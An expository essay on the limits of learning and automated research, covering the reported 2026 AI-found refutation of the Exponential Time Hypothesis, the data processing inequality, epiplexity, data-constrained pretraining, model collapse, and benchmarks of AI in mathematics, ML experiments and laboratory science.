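The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), a widely used assumption that Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was disproved in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to meet a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a stated value. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to ETH, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. In his 2016 post, Fortnow listed a stronger version, SETH, among the assumptions that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove soon.

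AI systems at two companies refuted both. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

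2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute ETH. Both results have computer-checked proofs. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written an 18-page elementary refutation by late November.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains why the saving appears only on very large inputs. Anthropic's algorithm turns 3-SAT into one enormous sum over a network in which every node is linked to every other. It rewrites the sum so that it can merge groups of nodes, then repeats the process on the merged network. Each level of merging squares the number of nodes the method requires but only multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. The algorithm beats the best older ones on general 3-SAT only when the exponent per bit falls to the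 order of one ten-thousandth, which takes about 27 levels and a number of nodes with tens of millions of digits.

The new algorithms would save time only on problems far too large to write down. For counting all solutions to 3-SAT problems with as many conditions as variables, Majdoddin lowered the break-even point from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions to about 2⁴²⁰, which still exceeds the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. For general 3-SAT, the estimated break-even point is 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables. According to a calculation that keeps only the main term of the running time, no algorithm built from the same kind of network grid can save time below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider computed from the parameters of OpenAI's algorithm that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. In Computational Complexity's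 *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the programs people already use for 3-SAT.

The refutation does not extend to all of NP either. Fortnow explains that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT requires too many variables. The problems in *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) require a solution whose parts are all connected, or can be paired off. The natural translation of these conditions uses on the order of n·log n variables, and even this modest increase cancels the saving.

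### Which learning limits lose support

ETH supported claims about how long it takes to find a rule *of a particular form*. Suppose a compound binds if it has every feature on at least one of three lists. Finding three lists that fit the data is at least as hard as three-colouring a network, which means giving each point one of three colours so that no two linked points match. To translate a network into data, we make each point a feature. For each point, we add a compound that binds and lacks only that feature. For each link, we add a compound that does not bind and lacks only the features for its two points.

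If three lists fit these data, we can colour the points by assigning a colour to each list and giving each point the colour of a list that its own compound satisfies. Two linked points cannot share a colour, because their common list would then contain neither of their features, and the compound that lacks both would bind, contrary to the data. Conversely, any colouring gives three lists that fit the data, where the list for each colour contains every feature whose point has a different colour.

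ETH implied that three-colouring a network of n points takes at least 2^(cn) steps, and that finding the lists does too. That conclusion has lost its support, but a slightly weaker one remains plausible. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. Under that hypothesis, no algorithm can three-colour a network in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the lists.

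The chemist can still *predict* well. The compounds that bind can also be described as those with at least one feature from each of certain triples of features. A learner can start with every possible triple and strike out any triple from which some binding compound in the data has no feature. With 100 features there are 171,700 triples, counting those with repeats, so this is quick. But this method needs more data. About 2.4 million examples are enough for 5 percent risk, compared with 4,200 for a learner that could find the lists.

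Caleb Koch, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan used a randomised version of ETH in 2022 to show that learning small decision trees takes more than polynomial time if the learner has to return a tree. That assumption is now known to be false too, since any deterministic algorithm counts as a randomised one that ignores its coin flips. Fortnow stresses that a conclusion can be true even if the assumption behind its proof is false. Each theorem has to be checked separately to see whether the Satisfiability Hypothesis can replace ETH.

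The limits from cryptography do not depend on ETH. Fast factoring would break RSA, but factoring algorithms faster than 2^(cn) have existed for decades, and ciphers rely only on the absence of much faster ones. Noisy parity already had an algorithm whose exponent, n/log n, grows more slowly than the exponent in the new 3-SAT algorithms. A direct translation of noisy parity into 3-SAT also needs about n² variables, because each of the roughly n test results involves about n features.

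Many later results assume that *learning with errors* (LWE) or a related problem is hard. LWE resembles noisy parity, but with whole numbers instead of yes-or-no features. Each label is the remainder when a sum of the features, weighted by secret numbers, is divided by a fixed number, plus a small error. In 2006 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used related problems to show that combinations of many half-spaces are hard to learn, whatever form of rule the learner returns.

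Several new attacks on LWE appeared in 2026. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, solves it in 2^(Θ(n/log log n)) steps for some ranges of the error and the divisor, using barely more than n examples. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a note that ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, adapts the method that refuted ETH to some versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure, which are popular because they allow shorter keys. The note finds no problem size at which the attack would be practical. In late November 2026, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, reported that an AI at Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm that solves two structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in slightly more than polynomial time. The algorithm is impractical even for a large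 quantum computer, and it apparently doesn't break LWE without the extra structure.

| Limit on learning | What it assumes about computing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy parity with 1,000 features takes at least 1,900 tests | Nothing | Proved |
| Learning it from averages takes about 10²⁹⁵ queries | Nothing | Proved, for statistical queries only |
| Noisy parity takes about 2^(n/log n) steps | That no better algorithm exists | Conjectured |
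| No fast learner for small circuits | Secure pseudorandom functions | Conjectured; would imply P ≠ NP |
| No fast learner for simple formulas | That RSA or similar ciphers are secure | Conjectured; fails for a large quantum computer |
| No fast learner for combinations of many half-spaces | That problems related to LWE are hard | Conjectured |
| Fitting three lists takes 2^(cn) steps | ETH | Support lost; a slightly weaker bound is plausible |

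It is hard to judge how long the conjectured limits will last from failures to break them, even when AI does the trying. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's compilation of results that an internal OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, has 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science. None of their titles mentions a faster algorithm for noisy parity or a refutation of ETH, yet ETH was refuted less than three weeks later. A faster algorithm for noisy parity could also appear at any time, but it would still need at least 1,900 test results for the chemist's 1,000 features, unless the results were less noisy or the chemist already knew something about the list.

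## How far computation can stand in for data

Behind the minimum of 1,900 test results for finding the chemist's secret list lies a general theorem of information theory, the *data processing inequality*.

Let W be an unknown fact, such as the list of features, X the data, and Y anything that a computer produces from X, such as a trained model or a million invented examples. The *mutual information* I(W; X) is the number of bits by which seeing X reduces the uncertainty about W, on average. Because Y depends on W only through X, it is no help to someone who already has X, so I(W; Y | X) = 0. We can count the information that X and Y carry together in two ways:

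I(W; X, Y) = I(W; X) + I(W; Y | X) = I(W; X),

I(W; X, Y) = I(W; Y) + I(W; X | Y) ≥ I(W; Y).

It follows that I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X), so processing a dataset cannot add information about its source. One of the chemist's noisy test results contains at most half a bit of information about whether the compound really binds, and a network trained on a thousand copies of that result is subject to the same limit.

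Processing data doesn't always lose information either. Lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago define a *sufficient statistic* as a summary that keeps all the information the data contain about W. For a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias.

Yet models do improve by processing what they already have. Language models get better when they train on the same text several times, and sometimes when they train on text generated by a model. DeepMind's AlphaZero program became better at chess than any human without training on any human games.

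Part of the explanation is that the inequality limits how much information the data contain, and real learners extract only some of it. For example, 3,400 results almost certainly determine the chemist's list, but a learner that cannot find the list predicts no better than a coin flip. Suppose somebody with an enormous computer works out the list and adds it to the dataset. The dataset gains almost no information in the sense of the inequality, but the learner can now predict correctly whether any compound binds. The rest of the explanation is that some kinds of training use a source of truth other than the data, such as the rules of chess.

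### What a limited observer can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can find in data. They consider every program P that runs within a time limit T and assigns a probability to each possible dataset. The more probable P makes the actual data, the fewer bits it takes to write the data down with its help. The best program, P*, minimises the total

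|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed for the data. The *epiplexity* of the data (short for "epistemic complexity") is the length of P*. The second term, calculated for P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is the part that looks random to this observer.

Suppose a dataset has a million bits, and a 20,000-bit program predicts it well enough to encode it in 700,000 bits. If no other program within the time limit has a lower total of program length plus encoded data, the epiplexity is 20,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits. With more time, a 50,000-bit program might encode the data in 600,000 bits. The observer would then find more structure and less randomness in the same data.

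The extreme case is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random key into a long string and is related to the pseudorandom functions described earlier. If the key has 128 bits and the string has a million, an observer with unlimited computing power finds at most 128 bits of information in the string. Finzi and colleagues proved that an observer limited to polynomial time finds almost a million. For n output bits, the time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε, where ε is the observer's tiny advantage in telling the string from coin flips. The epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε, so to this observer the generator has created a great deal of randomness and practically no structure.

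A short computation can also create structure. A *cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted as well as possible. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the outcome was indistinguishable from random for them. Under rule 54, they kept improving throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high, even though each of the three rules takes only eight bits to specify.

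More computation does not always reveal more structure. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity first rose with computation, as the models learned how the moving patterns in the row behave. Beyond a certain point, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and epiplexity suddenly dropped. This model had probably learned the short rule itself, so it no longer needed a description of the patterns.

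A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. Using equal compute for each dataset, Finzi and colleagues found the most structure in web text, less in records of chess games and the least in small images, where more than 99 percent of the information was random. The order of the data also mattered, although it does not in classical information theory. Models trained on chess games with the final position placed before the moves predicted the data less accurately but learned more structure. After further training, they evaluated positions more accurately than models trained with the moves first. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery* (2026), a paper on AI in physics, suggests that order matters in the same way for sequences of simulations and experiments.

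For a fixed dataset, the estimated epiplexity approaches a ceiling as compute grows. If the loss follows a scaling law whose data term falls like 1/Dᵇ, where D is the size of the dataset, the ceiling is proportional to D^(1−b). If b is 0.3, doubling the data raises the ceiling by 62 percent, while more compute only brings the learner closer to it. This calculation uses the rough estimate of epiplexity and assumes that the scaling law holds without limit, so it is much less certain than the data processing inequality.

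### Unlimited computing on a fixed text

According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier work found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, but after that the gains from more computing shrink quickly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how far better methods could extend those gains with a fixed 200 million tokens of web text, roughly 1,500 novels, and no limit on computing.

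With standard methods, repeating the text too often or making the model too large increased the loss on new text, because the models memorised their training data. The best standard model had a loss of 3.75, equivalent to guessing among about 43 equally likely tokens.

Kim and colleagues then strengthened the *weight decay*, which shrinks a network's weights a little at every training step and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss now fell steadily as the number of weights N (in billions) grew, close to the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02. They also trained *ensembles*, which average the predictions of separately trained models. Each model tends to pick up different features of the text. They fitted one curve for the number of models in the ensemble and another for the models' size, and estimated from these that an infinite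 ensemble of infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17, equivalent to choosing among 24 equally likely tokens instead of 43.

They converted these losses into amounts of data by working out how many tokens the standard method would need for the same result.

| Method, on the same 200 million tokens | Data saving in models actually trained | Data saving extrapolated to infinite computing |
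|---|---|---|
| One model with strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble of such models | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The figure of 5.17 means the standard method would need about 1.03 billion tokens, which is within the range Kim and colleagues measured, since they tested that method on up to 1.6 billion. The loss of 3.17 is uncertain because they extrapolated it from ensembles of at most five models in four sizes. The saving of 3.75 times does not depend on such an extrapolation.

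A second experiment found a 17.5-fold saving in data, but the comparison was less even. Kim and colleagues took a language model with 3 billion weights, already trained on a large general collection, and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, using 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single model that used all 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2 percent. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised a single model's score from 30.6 to 35.8 percent. The 73-billion-token model had neither these changes nor an ensemble.

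None of these savings conflicts with the data processing inequality, because the standard method left information in the text unused. In PAC learning, a method that picks a single rule consistent with the data can also leave information unused.

The asymptote of 3.17 is the limit of one training method. If the extrapolation is right, that method can get arbitrarily close to 3.17 with these 200 million tokens, so the lowest achievable loss is at most 3.17 and could be much lower. Kim and colleagues also extrapolated their curves to infinite data, where the three methods' losses fall between 1.89 and 1.96. These losses would be equal if every method reached the entropy of text, which is the lowest loss any learner can achieve. But their closeness doesn't show that the methods reach it, because each curve is fitted to only four dataset sizes and similar methods could fall short by similar amounts.

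Later experiments reduced the loss further without new data. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a billion tokens. Adjusting the weights after every 64 passages instead of every 512 cut the loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Combining the documents into new passages on each pass, and changing how the model stores and regularises its representations of words, reduced it to 2.946. Adjusting the weights this often makes training slow because each adjustment must wait for the previous one. Min extrapolates that near-optimal training of a model with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion different tokens could take more than 20 years, however many processors are available.

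Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models to predict the next word both from ordinary passages and from passages with random words hidden. Adding the passages with hidden words to training that already used strong weight decay helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much data. They also found that the usual scaling law, which adds separate terms for model size and data, fits poorly when a model is trained repeatedly on the same data. Larger models gained more from extra data in their experiments, whereas the law predicts the same gain for models of every size.

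In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) combined 480 versions of a model, saved during five training runs on 100 million tokens, and reported a 12.9-fold data saving. Their baseline differs from the one Kim and colleagues used, and an ordinary ensemble of eight models already gave about a tenfold saving against it. Nobody has yet shown where such improvements must stop.

### Rules in place of observations

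The rules of noughts and crosses alone determine that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. A computer can establish this without observing a game, by working backwards through the 5,478 possible positions. Although chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, its rules also fix the correct result of each one. Someone who knows the rules and has unlimited computing power therefore has nothing to learn from watching chess. In terms of the inequality, the rules already contain all the information about who should win.

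AlphaZero approximates these results by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead from them, and the rules decide who has won at the end. The network then trains to predict the moves that the search preferred and the outcomes of the games. Each outcome is a correct label for that game, and it cost computing time instead of an observation. (A game between weak players may say little about who should have won, but this improves as the play does.)

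A proof checker has the same role in mathematics, since the axioms and rules of logic determine which proofs are valid. If a language model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 88 percent chance of producing at least one valid proof in 20 attempts, and the checker can identify it. Training on accepted proofs makes similar ones more likely. AI systems can therefore find new proofs without new observations of the world. Each accepted proof in this example carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information that the model could not reliably supply itself. The model learns nothing new from a problem it always solves, and has no accepted proof to learn from when it never solves one.

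Computation can replace observation only where known rules determine the correct answer. The hospital could have a program try millions of treatments on simulated patients, but the program would learn only what works in the simulation. If the simulation's builder wrongly assumed that the drug works, simulating more patients would only reinforce the error. Software tests are an intermediate case. Running them shows exactly whether a program passes, but a program that passes every test can still do the wrong thing on untested inputs.

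### Training on unchecked output

When nothing checks a model's output, retraining on it can make the model worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text the previous one had written. Over several generations, the models lost the rarer kinds of text and began to produce nonsense, a decline known as *model collapse*. The decline was much smaller when a tenth of the original text remained in the training data. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites similar declines in image and code generators.

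Rare cases can disappear when models learn from the output of earlier models. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of the original text, and each generation of a model learns word frequencies from 1,000 words that the previous generation wrote. The word has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the first sample. If it is absent, the model that learns from that sample gives it a frequency of zero, and it can never return. After ten generations, about 84 percent of words that started out this rare have disappeared. Each generation learns only from the previous one's output, so by the data processing inequality, information about the original text can never increase from one generation to the next.

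*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that adding generated data to earlier data, instead of replacing them, can keep errors within bounds, and that mixing in real data stabilises training. Researchers still disagree about how much generated data is safe. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion can cause a collapse. But Kim and colleagues lowered the loss by training a new model on a mixture of the 200 million real tokens and text from an earlier model of the same size. The new model had a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. This matched the loss they had extrapolated for a single infinitely large model.

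One explanation is that the new model combines what its teacher learned with what it learns itself from the real text, much as an ensemble would. Mandal and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by training each saved model on its predecessor's predicted probabilities as well as on the real text. Those probabilities show which other words were plausible, while the text contains only the word that came next. Part of the disagreement is also about terms. Yi and colleagues note that "model collapse" has no widely agreed formal definition.

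Yi and colleagues studied how filtering by a human or a better model affects retraining on generated examples. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The images became badly degraded without a filter, but with one they came to look about as good as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. The extra information came from the filter, which already encoded some knowledge of what digits should look like.

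An imperfect filter limits how accurate a model can become. For a simple linear model, Yi and colleagues proved that repeated retraining moves the estimate towards whatever the filter treats as the centre of the plausible range. Suppose the true value is 10 and the filter's centre is 9.5. A model that starts at 7 will improve for many rounds but end up at 9.5, so one that starts at 9.9 will eventually get worse. A stricter filter changes how fast this happens but not where the estimate ends up.

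Synthetic text can also bring in information from another model's training data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a larger outside model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. Training on the originals and the rewrites worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much real data. When the outside model instead inserted explanations into the original documents, the figure rose to 1.80. The outside model had trained on far more than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so these figures do not separate the effect of computation from the effect of that extra data. Kim and colleagues expect that a model trained only on the original data could produce similar gains at a larger scale, but they did not have the resources to test this.

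### Reaching the limit without moving it

The evidence indicates that more compute closes the gap between a learner and the limit set by its data but does not move that limit. In most experiments with text, nobody knows where the limit is, but Finzi and colleagues tested a case where it can be calculated. They trained models to predict the result of four steps of the cellular automaton rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, with h of the starting cells hidden. The hidden cells could be in any of 2ʰ states, so about h bits of the result were unpredictable from the visible cells. With enough training, the loss fell to h bits and levelled off there. The compute needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h. Lowering the loss further would have required revealing some of the hidden cells.

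## Which kinds of automated research the limits bind

How tightly the limits bind a field depends on where its evidence comes from. In some research, the researcher already has everything that determines the answer, so nothing like those hidden cells arises, while other research consists mostly of trying to learn what such cells contain.

| Source of evidence | Examples | Cost of one more observation | What limits the research |
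|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms and a proof checker | Mathematics, formally verified software | Computing time only | Long searches, and questions that no algorithm can settle |
| Runs of a program | Machine learning, simulation studies | Computing time, sometimes a lot | The number of informative runs, paid for in compute |
| Tests on physical material | Chemistry, biology, drug trials | Time, material and labour | Sample complexity and noise |
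| Records of events that nobody controls | Economic history, palaeontology | Often no price can buy one | Non-identifiability |

Many projects mix these. A drug company may simulate a molecule, test it on cells and then search hospital records for side effects.

### Zhao's scale of feedback

Zhao sorts tasks by the quality of the feedback that a learner gets, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Level | Feedback | Expected effect of scaling up | Examples |
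|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: rival hypotheses predict the same observations | No learning | The halting problem, a measure that people have learned to game completely |
| 1 | Adversarial: the target moves in response to the learner | Unstable | Gaming a ranking algorithm |
| 2 | Noisy | Depends on the amount of data | Image classification, spam detection |
| 3 | Indirect: wrong hypotheses eventually fail, but nothing confirms the right one | Converges without confirmation | Learning a language from examples, testing programs |
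| 4 | Direct: a checker judges every output at once | Predictable progress | Compiling code, checking formal proofs |

Zhao asks why language models have improved at writing code more steadily than agents trained by reward have improved at most of their tasks, even though one wrong character can ruin a program. Zhao argues that a compiler identifies the line and the kind of error, while a reward after a long series of actions does not show which action earned it. The amount of data does not explain the difference, according to Zhao, because there is more ordinary text than code, and game-playing agents can generate as much experience as needed. Zhao concludes that the structure of a task predicts the benefit of scaling better than any property of the model.

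This mostly agrees with sorting research by its evidence. Mathematics is at level 4, laboratory science is at level 2, and judging whether the drug works from the hospital's records alone is at level 0. Level 1 is a useful addition because it covers research on people who react to the findings. For example, a forecast of share prices changes the prices once enough traders act on it.

But the scale doesn't account for how long feedback takes. A training run that takes an hour and a mouse study that takes a year can both be at level 2. The scale also mixes worst cases with typical ones. Zhao classifies the halting problem as "impossible", then reports that automated tools decided it for all 2,057 programs in a 2025 benchmark. No method works for every program, but the programs that people write are much easier. Predicting progress requires knowing whether a level describes the worst case or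 the typical one.

Zhao ranks theorem proving among the most learnable tasks, but also writes that today's AI systems "cannot prove mathematical theorems". AI systems have since proved many, which supports the ranking but contradicts the remark. The scale also implies that, with model design and amount of data held equal, performance should improve more predictably on tasks at higher levels. Zhao proposes testing this prediction but does not carry out the test.

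### Mathematics

Mathematicians need no sample, because the axioms already settle which proofs are valid. The difficulty is finding a proof. A computer can check a formal proof of 1,000 lines in moments, but there are far too many possible texts of that length to try them all, and if P ≠ NP, no fast method finds short proofs in every case.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof. A program that lists all proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof if one exists, but if none exists, it runs forever without showing that. In Zhao's terms, a proof gets level 4 feedback, while the question of whether a proof exists gets only level 3.

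Even mathematics has a counterpart to non-identifiability. The continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, is true in some mathematical universes that satisfy the usual axioms of set theory and false in others. No amount of reasoning from those axioms can settle it without adding a new one.

Within these limits, research has become very cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that resolve long-standing problems or make substantial progress on them, including new upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and exponentially better bounds on the size of error-correcting codes. An internal model found the arguments, using tokens that would cost roughly $2,000 in total. It then wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Since OpenAI selected the ten results,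 they do not show how often the model fails.

AI systems now prove theorems about learning too. A team of agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model found the sample compression theorem of November 2026 without help, at a cost of about $344. According to Cai and colleagues, the agents received the problem, three grades of success to aim for and no hints. Their first scheme kept on the order of d¹⁶ examples, ignoring logarithms. They improved this to d⁶, then d³, then d² log³ d, and finally d² log² d. For d = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of examples fell from 10¹⁶ to 100. Cai and colleagues then simplified the proof and connected it to earlier research.

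In another case, OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra wrote the first draft of *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) in mid-October, and later simplified it using a technique from a newly published paper. A *partial* rule may decline to predict for some inputs. For example, it might predict "binds" for charges well above t, "does not bind" for charges well below t, and make no prediction in between. Declining counts as a mistake. Researchers had known since 2021 that agnostic learning of such rules takes at least on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, but the best known method used more, by a factor of up to log²(d/ε). Zou removed that factor, which is about 36 when d = 20 and ε is 5 percent.

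The proof uses a learner that predicts one compound's label from all the others. The learner flips each known label with some probability β. It then adds the new compound, first with one label and then with the other, and compares how many mistakes the best rule makes in each case. Its prediction is the average of this comparison over all patterns of flips and all values of β from 0, which leaves the labels unchanged, to ½, which turns them into coin flips. When each compound in turn is the unknown one, the learner's average error equals the best rule's error plus half of a measure of how well the class can fit labels chosen by coin flip. Zou proves that this measure is at most of order √(d/n).

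Neither result changed a limit on learning. The smallest compression size that suffices for every class of VC dimension d is fixed, and the agents only lowered the known upper bound on it. For partial rules, the upper and lower bounds on sample complexity now have the same order, so no learner can achieve a better rate. AI can overturn a conjectured limit, as it did in October 2026 with computer-checked refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it could overturn a proved limit only by finding a mistake in the proof.

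### Research that runs on computers

In machine learning, a researcher's experiments are computations. The program, training data and random seed determine the result of a training run, so by the data processing inequality, somebody with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from carrying it out. Real researchers usually can't find the result with less compute than the run takes, so each observation uses compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms account for most of the recent gains in what models can do.

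*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems use that compute on eight new, open-ended tasks typical of advanced AI research. The model being tested designs an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model interprets the result and designs the next one. Every model works with the same coding agent, so that programming skill does not affect the comparison. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of use on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

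Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the compute counts as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of 20 models from 2023 to 2026, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency. At that rate, it needs about 17 chip-hours to match what an expert achieves in 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The efficiency estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks, and its 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

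The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The newest models therefore reach a good result much sooner, without a matching gain in their final scores.

Such gains show that people used more experiments than they needed, but not how far the models are from the fewest possible. The chemist who looks for the charge t above which compounds bind needs nine well-chosen tests, and eight are not always enough. If a person uses 300 tests and a program uses 130, the program is 2.3 times as efficient but still uses 14 times the minimum. If the person uses 21 and the program nine, the ratio is the same, but the program cannot improve further. A trend does not reveal the distance either. If a program started at 130 tests and halved the number every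 three months, it would reach about eight after a year, which is too few. The trend would have to stop before then, but the results from the first nine months would not show this.

Nobody knows the minimum number of training runs needed for the tasks in TasteVal. It may be very low, because a training run gives much more information than a yes or a no. If there are a million candidate designs and each run can have 1,000 distinguishable results, two runs could in principle identify the best design. In practice, runs are noisy, and it may be hard to find runs that are this informative. An agent that compares thousands of designs on one stored test set is also subject to the limits on adaptive questions, so some of its apparent gains may come from chance patterns in that set.

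TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on, although Sherburn counts choosing the problem as part of research taste too. Anthropic came closer to testing that choice with 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety. Models picked the proposal that experienced researchers preferred about 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. The models did only a little better than guessing, which would score 50 percent with a standard error of about 5 points on 92 pairs.

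### Laboratory science

In mathematics and program search, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and check each using almost no time or compute. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

A recent result in protein design shows what such a test adds. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, about 11 percent of the designs bound, with evidence of binding across five targets.

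If nothing distinguishes the good designs in advance, an error-free test of one design adds about half a bit of information to what the model's reasoning provided. A laboratory that wants a 95 percent chance of finding at least one binder has to test 26 designs, assuming that each has the same independent chance of binding. For proteins drawn from a random library in which one in 1,000 binds (an invented figure), it would have to test about 3,000. The model's prior knowledge therefore saves thousands of tests, but the laboratory still has to run the other 26.

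Here, unlike in TasteVal, we can calculate how much room for improvement is left. At an 11 percent success rate, finding a binder takes about nine tests on average. A perfect designer would still need one test to confirm each binder, so better design can reduce the number of tests by at most a factor of about nine. Finding out whether a binder is of any use in a patient takes other tests.

AI systems seem to be worse at choosing laboratory experiments than computer experiments. The 20 tasks in *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) come from real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives the records that existed at the time, without the laboratory's interpretation, and has to commit to a next step. Its answer is checked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided, and its score is the share it meets. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 met about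 41 percent, and three other agents met between 18 and 30 percent. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

The laboratory's decision may not have been the best one, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been sensible alternatives. Reilly and colleagues also ran each agent only once per task. Even so, Opus 5.5, which beat experts at planning training runs, met only two criteria in five here. This may be because a model in training can practice on many small computer experiments and see the results within minutes, but cannot do this with cell cultures.

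Waiting for results adds a further limit. If each test of the chemist's threshold t takes a week, nine tests in sequence take nine weeks. The chemist can instead finish in two weeks by running 22 tests a week, or in one week by running 499 at once. With k simultaneous tests, the threshold can fall into any of k + 1 gaps, so r rounds can distinguish at most (k + 1)ʳ cases, and finding t to within 0.001 requires distinguishing 500. An AI system that plans each round in seconds still has to choose between taking more weeks and using more material.

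Another part of laboratory science is finding a formula that explains the measurements, known as *symbolic regression*. A program builds formulas from a small set of operators, such as addition, multiplication and sine, and looks for one that fits. People often call this hopeless because the number of possible formulas explodes. Kocabay, Akkuş and Yalçın (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery*, reply that the explosion makes the *search* expensive but says little about how much *data* it takes to trust the formula. Their bound on the gap between a formula's error on the data and its true error is of order

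(√2·K·b·L)^(m−1)/√n,

where K is the number of operators, b the number of inputs an operator can take, L the most that an operator can magnify a small change in its inputs, and m the number of levels in the formula.

The bound does not include the number of possible formulas, but it still grows exponentially with the number of levels. With six operators, two inputs each and L = 1, each additional level multiplies the bound by 17 and the amount of data that suffices by 288. Kocabay and colleagues summarise their bound as Lᵐ/√n, treating the factor containing K and b as constant. In their experiments on artificial data, the gap tended to grow with Lᵐ/√n, which supports the general direction of the bound but not its size.

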